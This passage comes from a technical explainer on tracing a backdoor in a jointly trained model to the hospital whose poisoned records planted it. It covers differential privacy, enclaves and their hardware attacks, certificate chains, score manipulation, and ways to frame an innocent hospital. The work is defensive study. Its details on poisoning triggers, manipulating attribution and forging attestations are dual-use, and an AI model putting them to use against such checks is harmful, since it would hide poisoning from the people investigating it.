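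Damping, which adds a constant to the curvature, is of limited help. If the curvature is never negative, a damping of 0.001 limits the amplification to a factor of 1,000, which would still require far too much noise. If some curvatures are negative, damping can increase the amplification. For example, adding a damping of 0.01 to a curvature of −0.01 gives zero, which has no inverse. Fu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that most curvatures lay between −0.01 and 0.01.

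Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, limits the sensitivity, but both low and high limits cause problems. In the same network, most influence scores were close to zero, some around 0.00001, while a few outliers reached about 10. A low limit makes those outliers, which may be the records an investigator wants, look like any other record that reaches it. A high limit preserves them but requires enough noise to obscure all the other scores. Even with tight clipping, the estimated sensitivity stayed larger than the average score.

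Shapley values, a common alternative, had similar problems. A record's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it to every possible subset of the other data. Fu and colleagues changed one label in a small set of digits and measured the largest change in any score. For most ways of estimating the values, that change was between 1 and 5 times the average score, and for the crudest it was over 100 times.

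Another approach is to add noise during training, which can make every saved checkpoint differentially private. An owner who compares their own record's gradient with a query's at those checkpoints then learns little more about anyone else's data. The noise also changes which records rank as most influential. In a test on photographs, only 52% of the 100 most influential records stayed the same when the researchers added noise at an epsilon of 68, which is very weak protection, and 47% stayed the same at an epsilon of 4. Finding mislabelled images still worked fairly well, which suggests that noise harms the exact ranking more than the detection of bad data.

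This guarantee doesn't hold against an investigator who sees everyone's scores, because each score depends directly on a record the investigator isn't supposed to know. Fu and colleagues know of no efficient way to publish scores for a whole training set with such a guarantee.

### Scores made from counts

*Threshold KNN-Shapley* avoids the sensitivity problem by using a simpler model. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an example by a vote among the most similar training records. In the standard version, the k closest records vote, so adding one record can push another out and change many scores. The threshold version, also called truncated, lets every record within a fixed distance vote. A record's Shapley value then depends on only three facts about the other records:

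- how many there are
- how many lie within the distance
- how many of those have the correct label

Adding or removing one record changes each count by at most 1. At an epsilon of 0.1 and the paper's other settings, the standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 75 on each count. That noise would matter little if thousands of records lay within the distance. The paper reduces the noise by using random samples of the data.

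The researchers mislabelled 10% of the records and measured how often a mislabelled record got a lower value than a correctly labelled one. On the three datasets in their main comparison, this happened 82% to 93% of the time at an epsilon of 0.1. When they added noise to the standard version, the rate was about 50%, no better than chance. With random sampling, it was 69% to 88%. The program can calculate all the scores from the same noisy counts, so owners who share their scores learn nothing extra about other people's records.

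For the hospitals, these results are encouraging but limited. A nearest-neighbour score measures similarity, and similar records didn't necessarily cause the fault. Mislabelled records were also 400 times as common in the test as poisoned records are in the hospitals' pool. The guarantee again applies when each owner receives only their own score. It also allows a small probability, called delta, that the limit fails, and delta in the test was one in 10,000. *The Price of Selection in Differential Privacy* (2017) says delta is usually much less than one divided by the number of records, which for the hospitals would be much less than one in a million.

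### How private can an accusation be?

Naming Hospital 7 necessarily reveals something about its data. Differential privacy puts a number on the minimum. Suppose the guarantee covers whole contributors, so that replacing all of one hospital's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Compare the actual pool with one in which Hospital 7's data are clean:

P(program names Hospital 7, given poisoned data) ≤ e^ε × P(program names Hospital 7, given clean data)

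If the program must name a guilty hospital 90% of the time and an innocent one 0.1% of the time, then 0.9 ≤ e^ε × 0.001, so epsilon must be at least ln 900, or about 6.8. This ignores delta, which should be too small to matter here. *The Price of Selection in Differential Privacy* uses the same kind of argument to show that a result is not differentially private if an attacker can use it to reliably tell whether a person is in the dataset.

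An epsilon of 6.8 gives the hospital weak protection, but its patients can have much stronger protection. If the guarantee covers single records, replacing the 250 poisoned ones can multiply the probability of an accusation by at most e^ε per record, or e^(250ε) in total. Epsilon per record then has to be at least 6.8/250, or about 0.027. At that level, changing one patient's record would change the probability by less than 3% of its value.

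| Minimum epsilon for 90% detection | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contributor | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| One record, 250 poisoned | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| One record, 50 poisoned | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

These necessary conditions limit how well any method can do, but they don't guarantee that any method can reach that limit. An influence score, for example, might need a far higher epsilon to achieve the same detection rate.

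A noisy phrase count could come close to the minimum epsilon in the easiest case. Suppose the program counts each hospital's records that contain the odd phrase and no warning, adds Laplace noise with a scale of 32, and names any hospital whose noisy count is above 199. A hospital with no such records has a 0.1% chance of being named, and Hospital 7, with 250, has a 90% chance. Replacing one record changes a count by at most 1, so epsilon per record is 1/32, or about 0.031, just above the minimum.

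Protecting whole hospitals also requires a cap on each hospital's count. Without one, a hospital could change its count by up to 100,000, and enough noise to hide that change would obscure a count of 250. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) considers limiting how much each participant can contribute. If the program treats any count above 250 as 250, one hospital can change the result by at most 250, and epsilon per hospital is 250/32, or about 7.8.

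This method works only if the doctor has found the phrase and the search can identify the poisoned records. Its guarantee covers the count but not what the trained model reveals. The guarantee would not hold if the program instead counted records with high influence scores, because replacing one record could change the model and move many other records' scores across the cut-off. Adding noise during training might solve this, but nobody appears to have tested it for naming contributors.

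The hospitals also have to choose the unit of protection, such as a letter or a patient. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) points out that a Facebook data release protected single actions, which is weaker than protecting users. Similarly, under the phrase count, a patient with five discharge letters in the pool would have an epsilon of about 0.16, instead of the 0.031 for a single letter.

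### Controlling what investigators can ask

Noise protects patients best when the program also controls the queries. *UTrace* assumes that people who report faults are honest, and warns that a dishonest one could make up a case to incriminate a contributor. The hospitals' program could run the deployed model on the submitted notes and refuse the query if the fault doesn't appear. Otherwise, it could replace the real patient's notes with invented ones that contain the suspected trigger.

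Invented notes would prevent another leak that Fu and colleagues describe. A hospital that has the model's weights can calculate the gradients of its own records. With enough exact influence scores, it can then work out the query's gradient and perhaps reconstruct parts of the query. If the query were the doctor's letter, the accused hospital could learn about another hospital's patient.

An authorised query can still be harmful. An investigator might submit a patient's name as the suspected trigger, and a count without noise would show which hospital treated that patient. Checking each query separately isn't enough, because two acceptable answers can be combined to reveal a third. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) uses this effect deliberately. Ten participants fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model together, and the server could see only the sum of a group's updates. Three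 of the participants had trained on watermarked documents, which leave a detectable pattern in a model.

For each participant, the server averaged five sums of updates from random groups of six that included the participant. It then subtracted the average of five sums from random groups of five that did not. The other participants' updates mostly cancelled out, leaving an estimate of that participant's update. After five rounds of training, the method identified all three without flagging anyone else, in all four main settings. The work covered participants who followed the protocol, so it provides little evidence about deliberate poisoning.

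This shows that a system can identify a contributor without seeing any contributor's update directly, and that a minimum group size protects contributors less than it seems to. An investigator who can ask for the total score of any five or more hospitals can subtract the total for Hospitals 1 to 5 from the total for Hospitals 1 to 6 to get Hospital 6's exact score. Zhang and colleagues reject combinations of groups in which all participants but one would cancel exactly. The hospitals' program should likewise check each new query against all earlier ones.

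Limits on the number of queries are easier to set when each answer has a known epsilon, because the epsilons add up. At 0.031 per record, the program could answer 32 phrase counts before the total reached 1. It should return the stored answer when someone repeats a question, since averaging 100 fresh answers would reduce the noise to a tenth. With a strict limit, a hospital with something to hide could use up the allowance on trivial reports, and the program would then have to refuse the query that mattered. Giving each hospital a share and reserving some queries for the investigator would reduce this risk.

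A threshold that hides small counts also hides small attacks. A hospital with 90 poisoned records, which can be enough to plant a backdoor, would almost always go unnamed with a cut-off of 199. Lowering the cut-off would lead to more innocent hospitals being named unless the noise were also reduced, which would weaken patients' privacy. Without noise, a threshold doesn't guarantee privacy, because an investigator who can vary the query may find two versions that differ by one patient's record and give different answers.

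### Releasing details in stages

The hospitals can limit the damage from a false accusation by releasing more detail only when the previous result justifies it:

1. The program confirms that the fault depends on a trigger and that the general-purpose model doesn't have it. This requires no access to the training records, so it discloses almost nothing about individual patients beyond what the model already does.
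2. The program names a hospital to the investigator alone, using a noisy count or another approved method. This may still damage the hospital's reputation if the name leaks.
3. A model trained on that hospital's data alone shows whether those data are enough to cause the fault. The program releases only the result on invented patients and erases the model.
4. The accused hospital receives the numbers of its own suspicious records and checks them against its files. It may also learn how the program detected them, which could help it hide poison in future.
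5. If the hospital disputes the finding, the program opens a few of the sealed records for the investigator. The patients in those records lose their privacy with respect to the investigator, whether or not the hospital is guilty.

An investigator who can open the sealed originals doesn't need the hospital to hand over its records, unlike in CalTrain. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses a related design for data markets. Each provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data, and the system records which rows belong to which provider, so it can later open just one provider's rows. Outside verifiers, such as regulators, work only with public information and never see the providers' scores. The hospitals could similarly let a regulator check how the program reached its finding without reading any letters.

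The noise calculations no longer protect a record once the program opens it, so the hospitals should agree in advance how many records it may open and who must approve opening them. Ten would often be enough. If all ten contained the odd phrase and left out a warning their patients needed, reading the other 240 would add little to the case against Hospital 7's data.

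## Can data leak or the answer be falsified despite the enclave?

Releasing details in stages controls only what the program deliberately outputs. The cloud operator can learn from watching the program run, and someone who breaks the hardware's protection may not need the output. The answer could also be wrong, even if every signature on it is valid, because the program searched the wrong data.

### What the operator can see during a search

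Memory encryption hides the data a program reads but not where in memory that data is. The operator manages the computer's memory in units called pages, usually 4 KB each, and can often find out which pages a protected program uses. The operator also runs the disks, so it sees which sealed blocks the program fetches.

The exact phrase search leaks a lot through the pages it reads. To look up "keeps a spare kite", the program repeatedly halves an alphabetical list, so its reads close in on the phrase's position. With 500 million entries of four bytes, the list fills about 490,000 pages. An operator who sees which page is read last can locate the phrase to within one part in 490,000 of the alphabetical order. The operator might then use a similar list made from public medical text to guess how the phrase begins. The program also looks up each match to find its record. If the pool stores each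 hospital's records together, 250 reads from Hospital 7's part of the text reveal the result.

A search by influence scores reads every record's gradient in the same order for every query, so an operator watching the reads learns nothing from them. An ordinary program leaks data when it picks the highest scores, because it keeps a shortlist and changes it only when a new record beats the lowest score on it. Searching a million records in random order for the top 32 would change the shortlist about 360 times. An operator who could see each change, and which entry it replaced, would learn exactly which records were on the final shortlist.

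The time a query takes can also leak information, since a search that does extra work for each match takes longer when there are more matches. The program can prevent this by taking the same total time to answer every query. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on GPUs restricts fine-grained timers and disables profiling tools to limit such leaks. However, the encrypted transfers between processor and GPU pass through memory shared with the host, which can presumably still see when they happen and how large they are.

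Researchers have demonstrated such leaks on current hardware. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google. The paper describes how a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine when the program's memory accesses depend on secrets. Intel says software inside the machine can prevent this by following its guidance, which leaves the work to whoever writes the attribution program. AMD's *SNPeek* concerns a toolkit that measures similar leaks on production SEV-SNP machines, and AMD puts the techniques in a category it already knew about. Gu and colleagues assumed that someone had already checked CalTrain's enclave code for such leaks.

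### Picking the top scores without showing which they are

*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) proposes data-oblivious algorithms for organisations that pool data in an enclave. A data-oblivious program accesses memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the secret data. Someone who watches the pattern learns only facts that were already public, such as the number of records.

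An oblivious program can find the top k scores with k slots. It compares each new record with the one in the first slot, leaves the higher-scoring record there and carries the other to the next slot, where it repeats the comparison. After the last slot, it discards the record it is still carrying. It rewrites every slot for every new record, even when the slot's contents stay the same.

The program also has to avoid an instruction such as "swap if the new score is higher", because the operator may be able to tell whether the swap happened. It can use arithmetic instead. It sets b to 1 if the carried score is higher than the slot's and to 0 otherwise, then calculates both new values from the old ones:

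new slot = b × carried + (1 − b) × slot

new carried = b × slot + (1 − b) × carried

The hospital's number moves with the score in the same way. With two slots and five records, the selection goes as follows:

| Record from | Score | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 (Hospital 4) | Empty | Empty |
| Hospital 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 (Hospital 7) | 0.3 (Hospital 4) | Empty |
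| Hospital 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 (Hospital 7) | 0.5 (Hospital 2) | 0.3 |
| Hospital 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 (Hospital 7) | 0.8 (Hospital 7) | 0.5 |
| Hospital 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 (Hospital 7) | 0.8 (Hospital 7) | 0.1 |

The operator sees the program read and write both slots five times, and would see the same with any other scores.

An ordinary program needs about one comparison per record, while this oblivious method needs k. For a million records, that means 32 million comparisons for the top 32 and 250 million for the top 250. When k exceeds about 110, sorting the whole list with a fixed sequence of about 110 million comparisons takes less work. If one core does 100 million comparisons per second, finding the top 32 takes about a third of a second. A batch of 1,000 such queries would take over five minutes on one core, longer than the influence search itself, but about ten seconds on 32 cores. These are estimates,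 since nobody appears to have timed an oblivious attribution search in an enclave.

For the phrase search, the simplest remedy is to search without an index. The hospitals' text takes up only about 2 GB, so the program can read all of it for every query, do the same work at every position and add 0 or 1 to the hospital's count. This should take seconds instead of milliseconds. The program should also read all the text when it opens the ten suspicious records for an investigator, because fetching only those records would show the operator which ones they are. Reading everything for each query would be far too slow for a pretraining dataset.

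### Attacks that break the protection

An oblivious program hides its access pattern, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can read the memory or forge an attestation. Four attacks published since September 2025 do one or both. All four require physical access to the server to place a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Published | Memory | Products affected | Result |
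|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | The attacker gets around memory encryption |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | The attacker extracts a key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The attacker extracts secret keys, including attestation keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The processor accepts old data as current, and on TDX the attacker can forge attestations |

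Of the 2025 attacks, TEE.fail matters most because it works on DDR5 memory, which new servers use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. They could also use the keys to run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without protection while the machine appeared protected. The hospitals therefore can't trust the confidential GPUs in their plan unless they can also trust the processor next to them.

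*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, says the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes and the WireTap attack under 45. It also says the TEE.fail team forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checking procedure gave it the highest trust level.

Neither Intel nor AMD has promised a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that it does not design its products to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to the Ritual post, the weakness lasts as long as the hardware, because no update can change how these processors encrypt memory. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD does offer updates against another physical attack,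 although it also considers that one outside SEV-SNP's scope.

The security problem had worsened by late 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from parts costing $159, that stops some new values from reaching memory, so the old ones stay there. The processor can confirm that data are encrypted but not that they are current, or "fresh". *DDRop* shows that the hardware does not always detect replay, the substitution of old data for new, although Asad and Grunseid include replay among the kinds of tampering it detects.

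The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must already control the server's software, as a cloud operator does. On TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's private memory and made their own machine pass attestation as a trusted one. An optional, stricter TDX setting blocks the memory reads but not the false attestation.

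Two other attacks from 2026 require no physical access. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reports lets a malicious host read and change the memory of machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP and forge their attestations. *Mior* (2026) describes a different way to do the same. Manufacturers can often block software attacks with updates, so the hospitals' key service should refuse any machine whose attestation shows outdated firmware.

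A hospital can also check a genuine machine and still send its key to the wrong one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

The server's location therefore matters, because a guarded data centre makes a physical attack much harder. But an ordinary attestation doesn't always show that the server is in one. The Ritual post points out that an attestation from a TDX machine in Google's cloud looked the same as one from a machine in a basement. Intel has published a format in which an operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools to use it were not yet available at the time of the post.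 Such a statement would also give little protection against the operator, its dishonest employees or a government that orders it to give access.

### Why keeping sealed data raises the stakes

If the hospitals deleted their pool after training, an attacker would need a working attack during the few hours of training. But attribution requires the hospitals to keep the records, the gradient index or the checkpoints for as long as someone might report a fault. An operator can copy the sealed files today and wait for an attack on the hardware that can decrypt them. The hospitals might not notice, since copying an encrypted file leaves the original unchanged.

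A forged attestation is especially dangerous here because it could cause the key service to release the keys to everything, while reading a machine's memory exposes only what the machine is processing at the time. Even a 2% chance of this each year would become 18% over ten years, and many patients' diagnoses would still be sensitive then.

The key service in Citadel++, the training system by Chen and colleagues, discards the keys once it has shared them with the training machines, so the model's owner can't use the data again without the dataset owners. The hospitals could likewise supply their keys again for each investigation. This would protect the sealed pool from a forged attestation between investigations, but a guilty hospital could block an investigation by refusing to supply its key.

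A compromise is to split each key into ten shares, one per hospital, so that any seven can rebuild it. No single hospital could then block an investigation, and an attacker would have to deceive seven hospitals during an agreed time window. One forged attestation might still deceive all seven, because they would all check it in the same way. The hospitals should also delete what they no longer need. For example, if they plan to use only influence scores, they could keep the index and delete the records, but they could then no longer open suspicious letters or retrain the model.

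### Tying the answer to the right data

Suppose that the hardware holds and that the report names Hospital 3. Before accepting this, Hospital 3 would want evidence that the program searched the records it supplied, using the model that developed the fault. A single attestation of the attribution program doesn't provide that. The evidence has to connect seven things:

| What the evidence must fix | What a cheat could otherwise do |
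|---|---|
| Dataset hashes | Replace the poisoned records with clean ones before the search |
| Contributor labels | Move the poisoned records into Hospital 3's share |
| Training code and settings | Present the result of a different training run |
| Finished model and checkpoints | Score the records against another model |
| Gradient index | Remove Hospital 7's highest-scoring records |
| Attribution code | Use a program that never names Hospital 7 |
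| Query | Submit a different letter |

Citadel++ provides most of what the hospitals need for training. It builds on confidential containers and extends the attestation to the operating system. The first software the machine loads contains hashes of the operating system's core and startup files, and checks the files against those hashes. The containers' policy also stops administrators from logging in afterwards. The training code runs in a separate process with no network access and a new, empty workspace at every step. This isolation added 3.6% to the time for training a transformer, the type of network behind language models. But Citadel++ covers only training and has no attribution step.

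A certificate could carry the evidence further. Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, describe a system that certifies what a program did with confidential files:

1. A process enclave creates a signing key when it starts and includes a hash of the matching public key in its attestation.
2. It sends the files and the program to a confidential virtual machine, which may have a confidential GPU.
3. That machine runs the program without network access and returns hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs.
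4. The enclave signs the hashes. Anyone can check the resulting certificate later, even after both machines have shut down.

The hospitals could link three of these certificates. The training certificate would record the ten dataset hashes and the hash of the finished model. The indexing certificate would record those hashes and the hash of the new index. The search certificate would record the index, the model, the query, the attribution program and the result. Hospital 3 could then check that each hash matched from one certificate to the next. Akkus and Rimac's format allows this because a certificate can include the certificates of its inputs.

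None of the 12 tested examples involved training a model or attributing its behaviour. In the closest example, the system ran a benchmark on a language model with 135 million parameters. The run took 65 minutes and produced a 25 KB certificate. Certificates grow with the number of files, and one reached about 178 MB. The hospitals could avoid such large certificates by recording one combined hash per hospital instead of a million separate ones.

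Contributor labels need extra protection. In CalTrain, each contributor encrypts its data with its own key, and the enclave rejects any batch that fails a check with that key. This stops an outsider from adding records to Hospital 3's share. But the enclave holds the same key as the hospital, so the check can't prove to anyone else where a record came from. If each hospital also signed its combined hash with a private key that it never shared, it could not later deny supplying the data, and nobody else could supply data in its name. An intruder in the hospital's own systems could still add records before the hospital signed.

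Both systems assume that the TEE is intact. CACTEE's certificates depend on an SGX attestation, and an attacker who extracted an SGX signing key could forge the whole chain. Two operators could run the same search on hardware from different manufacturers and compare the hospitals they name. According to the Ritual post, a second operator makes a false answer easier to detect but also creates another place where the data could leak.

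### An old index that still decrypts

Hashes also don't show whether a file is the latest version. Suppose the hospitals build an index in January. In March, Hospital 7 adds new records, including the 250 poisoned ones, and the developer retrains the model. The enclave builds a second index, but the operator keeps the January one. When the investigator submits the faulty letter in June, the operator supplies the old index. It decrypts correctly and its certificate is genuine, but it contains none of the poisoned records.

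In this case, the investigator could notice that the January index and the March model have different training certificates. This check fails if the operator also supplies the January model and the investigator doesn't know which version produced the faulty letter. The optional timestamp in a CACTEE certificate wouldn't help, because it could show that the search took place in June but not that the index was current.

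The hospitals can prevent this by keeping their own record of the latest version. Each hospital could store hashes of the current model and index, which are only a few dozen bytes long, and the investigator would include them in the query. The program would run only with a model and index that matched those hashes. The operator could still withhold the current index, but everyone would see that the search had failed.

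DDRop shows that the same problem can occur in memory. A program can check the index's hash as it loads the file and still read old data from the same memory a moment later. Chen and colleagues do not analyse attacks that restore old data, but they cite defences that could be added.

### Correct programs with misleading scores

Attestation can't show that the attribution method is accurate. Some people have reasons to distort the attribution results, and they could do so without breaking into an enclave.

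The person who trains the model can manipulate the scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that a logistic regression model's weights can be changed to give chosen training records very different influence scores while keeping the model about as accurate. A developer who wanted to protect Hospital 7 could try something similar. An attested training run stops the developer from substituting such weights directly, because the weights have to come from the agreed code and data. Attestation would not help if the developer had hidden the manipulation in code that the hospitals approved.

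Contributors can influence the scores through the data they supply, and training in an enclave does not prevent this. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) considers contributors who are paid according to their records' scores. One attack uses the tendency of unusual records to score highly, and it raised the attacker's payment by 185% to 643%. In an investigation, a high score brings suspicion, so an attacker would want to raise someone else's score. An intruder with access to Hospital 3's systems could add unusual but harmless records there to draw attention away from Hospital 7.

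Dividing each gradient by its length and scoring the same records against a letter without the trigger should help here, as they do against honest mistakes. But apparently no one has tested either check against an attacker who knew about it and designed the records to pass it.

### Framing an innocent hospital

It may be easier to falsify the query than the scores. In the earlier example with two weights, the faulty letter's gradient was (2, 1), and record C scored −1.8 because it made the fault less likely. Suppose someone writes a letter whose gradient is (4, −1) and reports it as faulty:

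| Record | Score for the real faulty letter | Score for the invented letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | −2 |
| C | −1.8 | 2.4 |

Record C now ranks first, although nobody has changed the model, the index or the program. If Record C belongs to Hospital 3, a certificate would correctly show that Hospital 3's record had the highest score for that query. Any hospital with the model's weights can calculate a letter's gradient and keep editing the letter until it gets the ranking the hospital wants.

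Checking that the deployed model reproduces the fault rules out only letters that the model would never write. The investigator can also ask for several faulty letters from doctors at different hospitals, and accept a name only if most of the letters lead to it. A model trained on Hospital 3's data alone is a stronger check, because it is tested on invented patients that the person who reported the fault cannot control.

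An attacker can also prepare the false trail before training. Suppose 400 of Hospital 3's letters name its children's eye clinic, the Lantern Clinic. These children take no other medicines, so none of the letters needs a drug-interaction warning. Hospital 7 uses "Lantern Clinic" as the trigger in its 250 poisoned records. A doctor finds the phrase, and the investigator counts the records that contain it but have no warning. Hospital 3 ranks first with 400, ahead of Hospital 7 with 250.

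Training on Hospital 3's data alone might not clear the hospital. Its letters are correct, but they also link the clinic's name with the absence of a warning, so they could help create the backdoor. The program would do better to count only the letters that should have contained a warning, which it could identify by checking each patient's drugs against a list of known interactions. That count would be 0 for Hospital 3 and 250 for Hospital 7.
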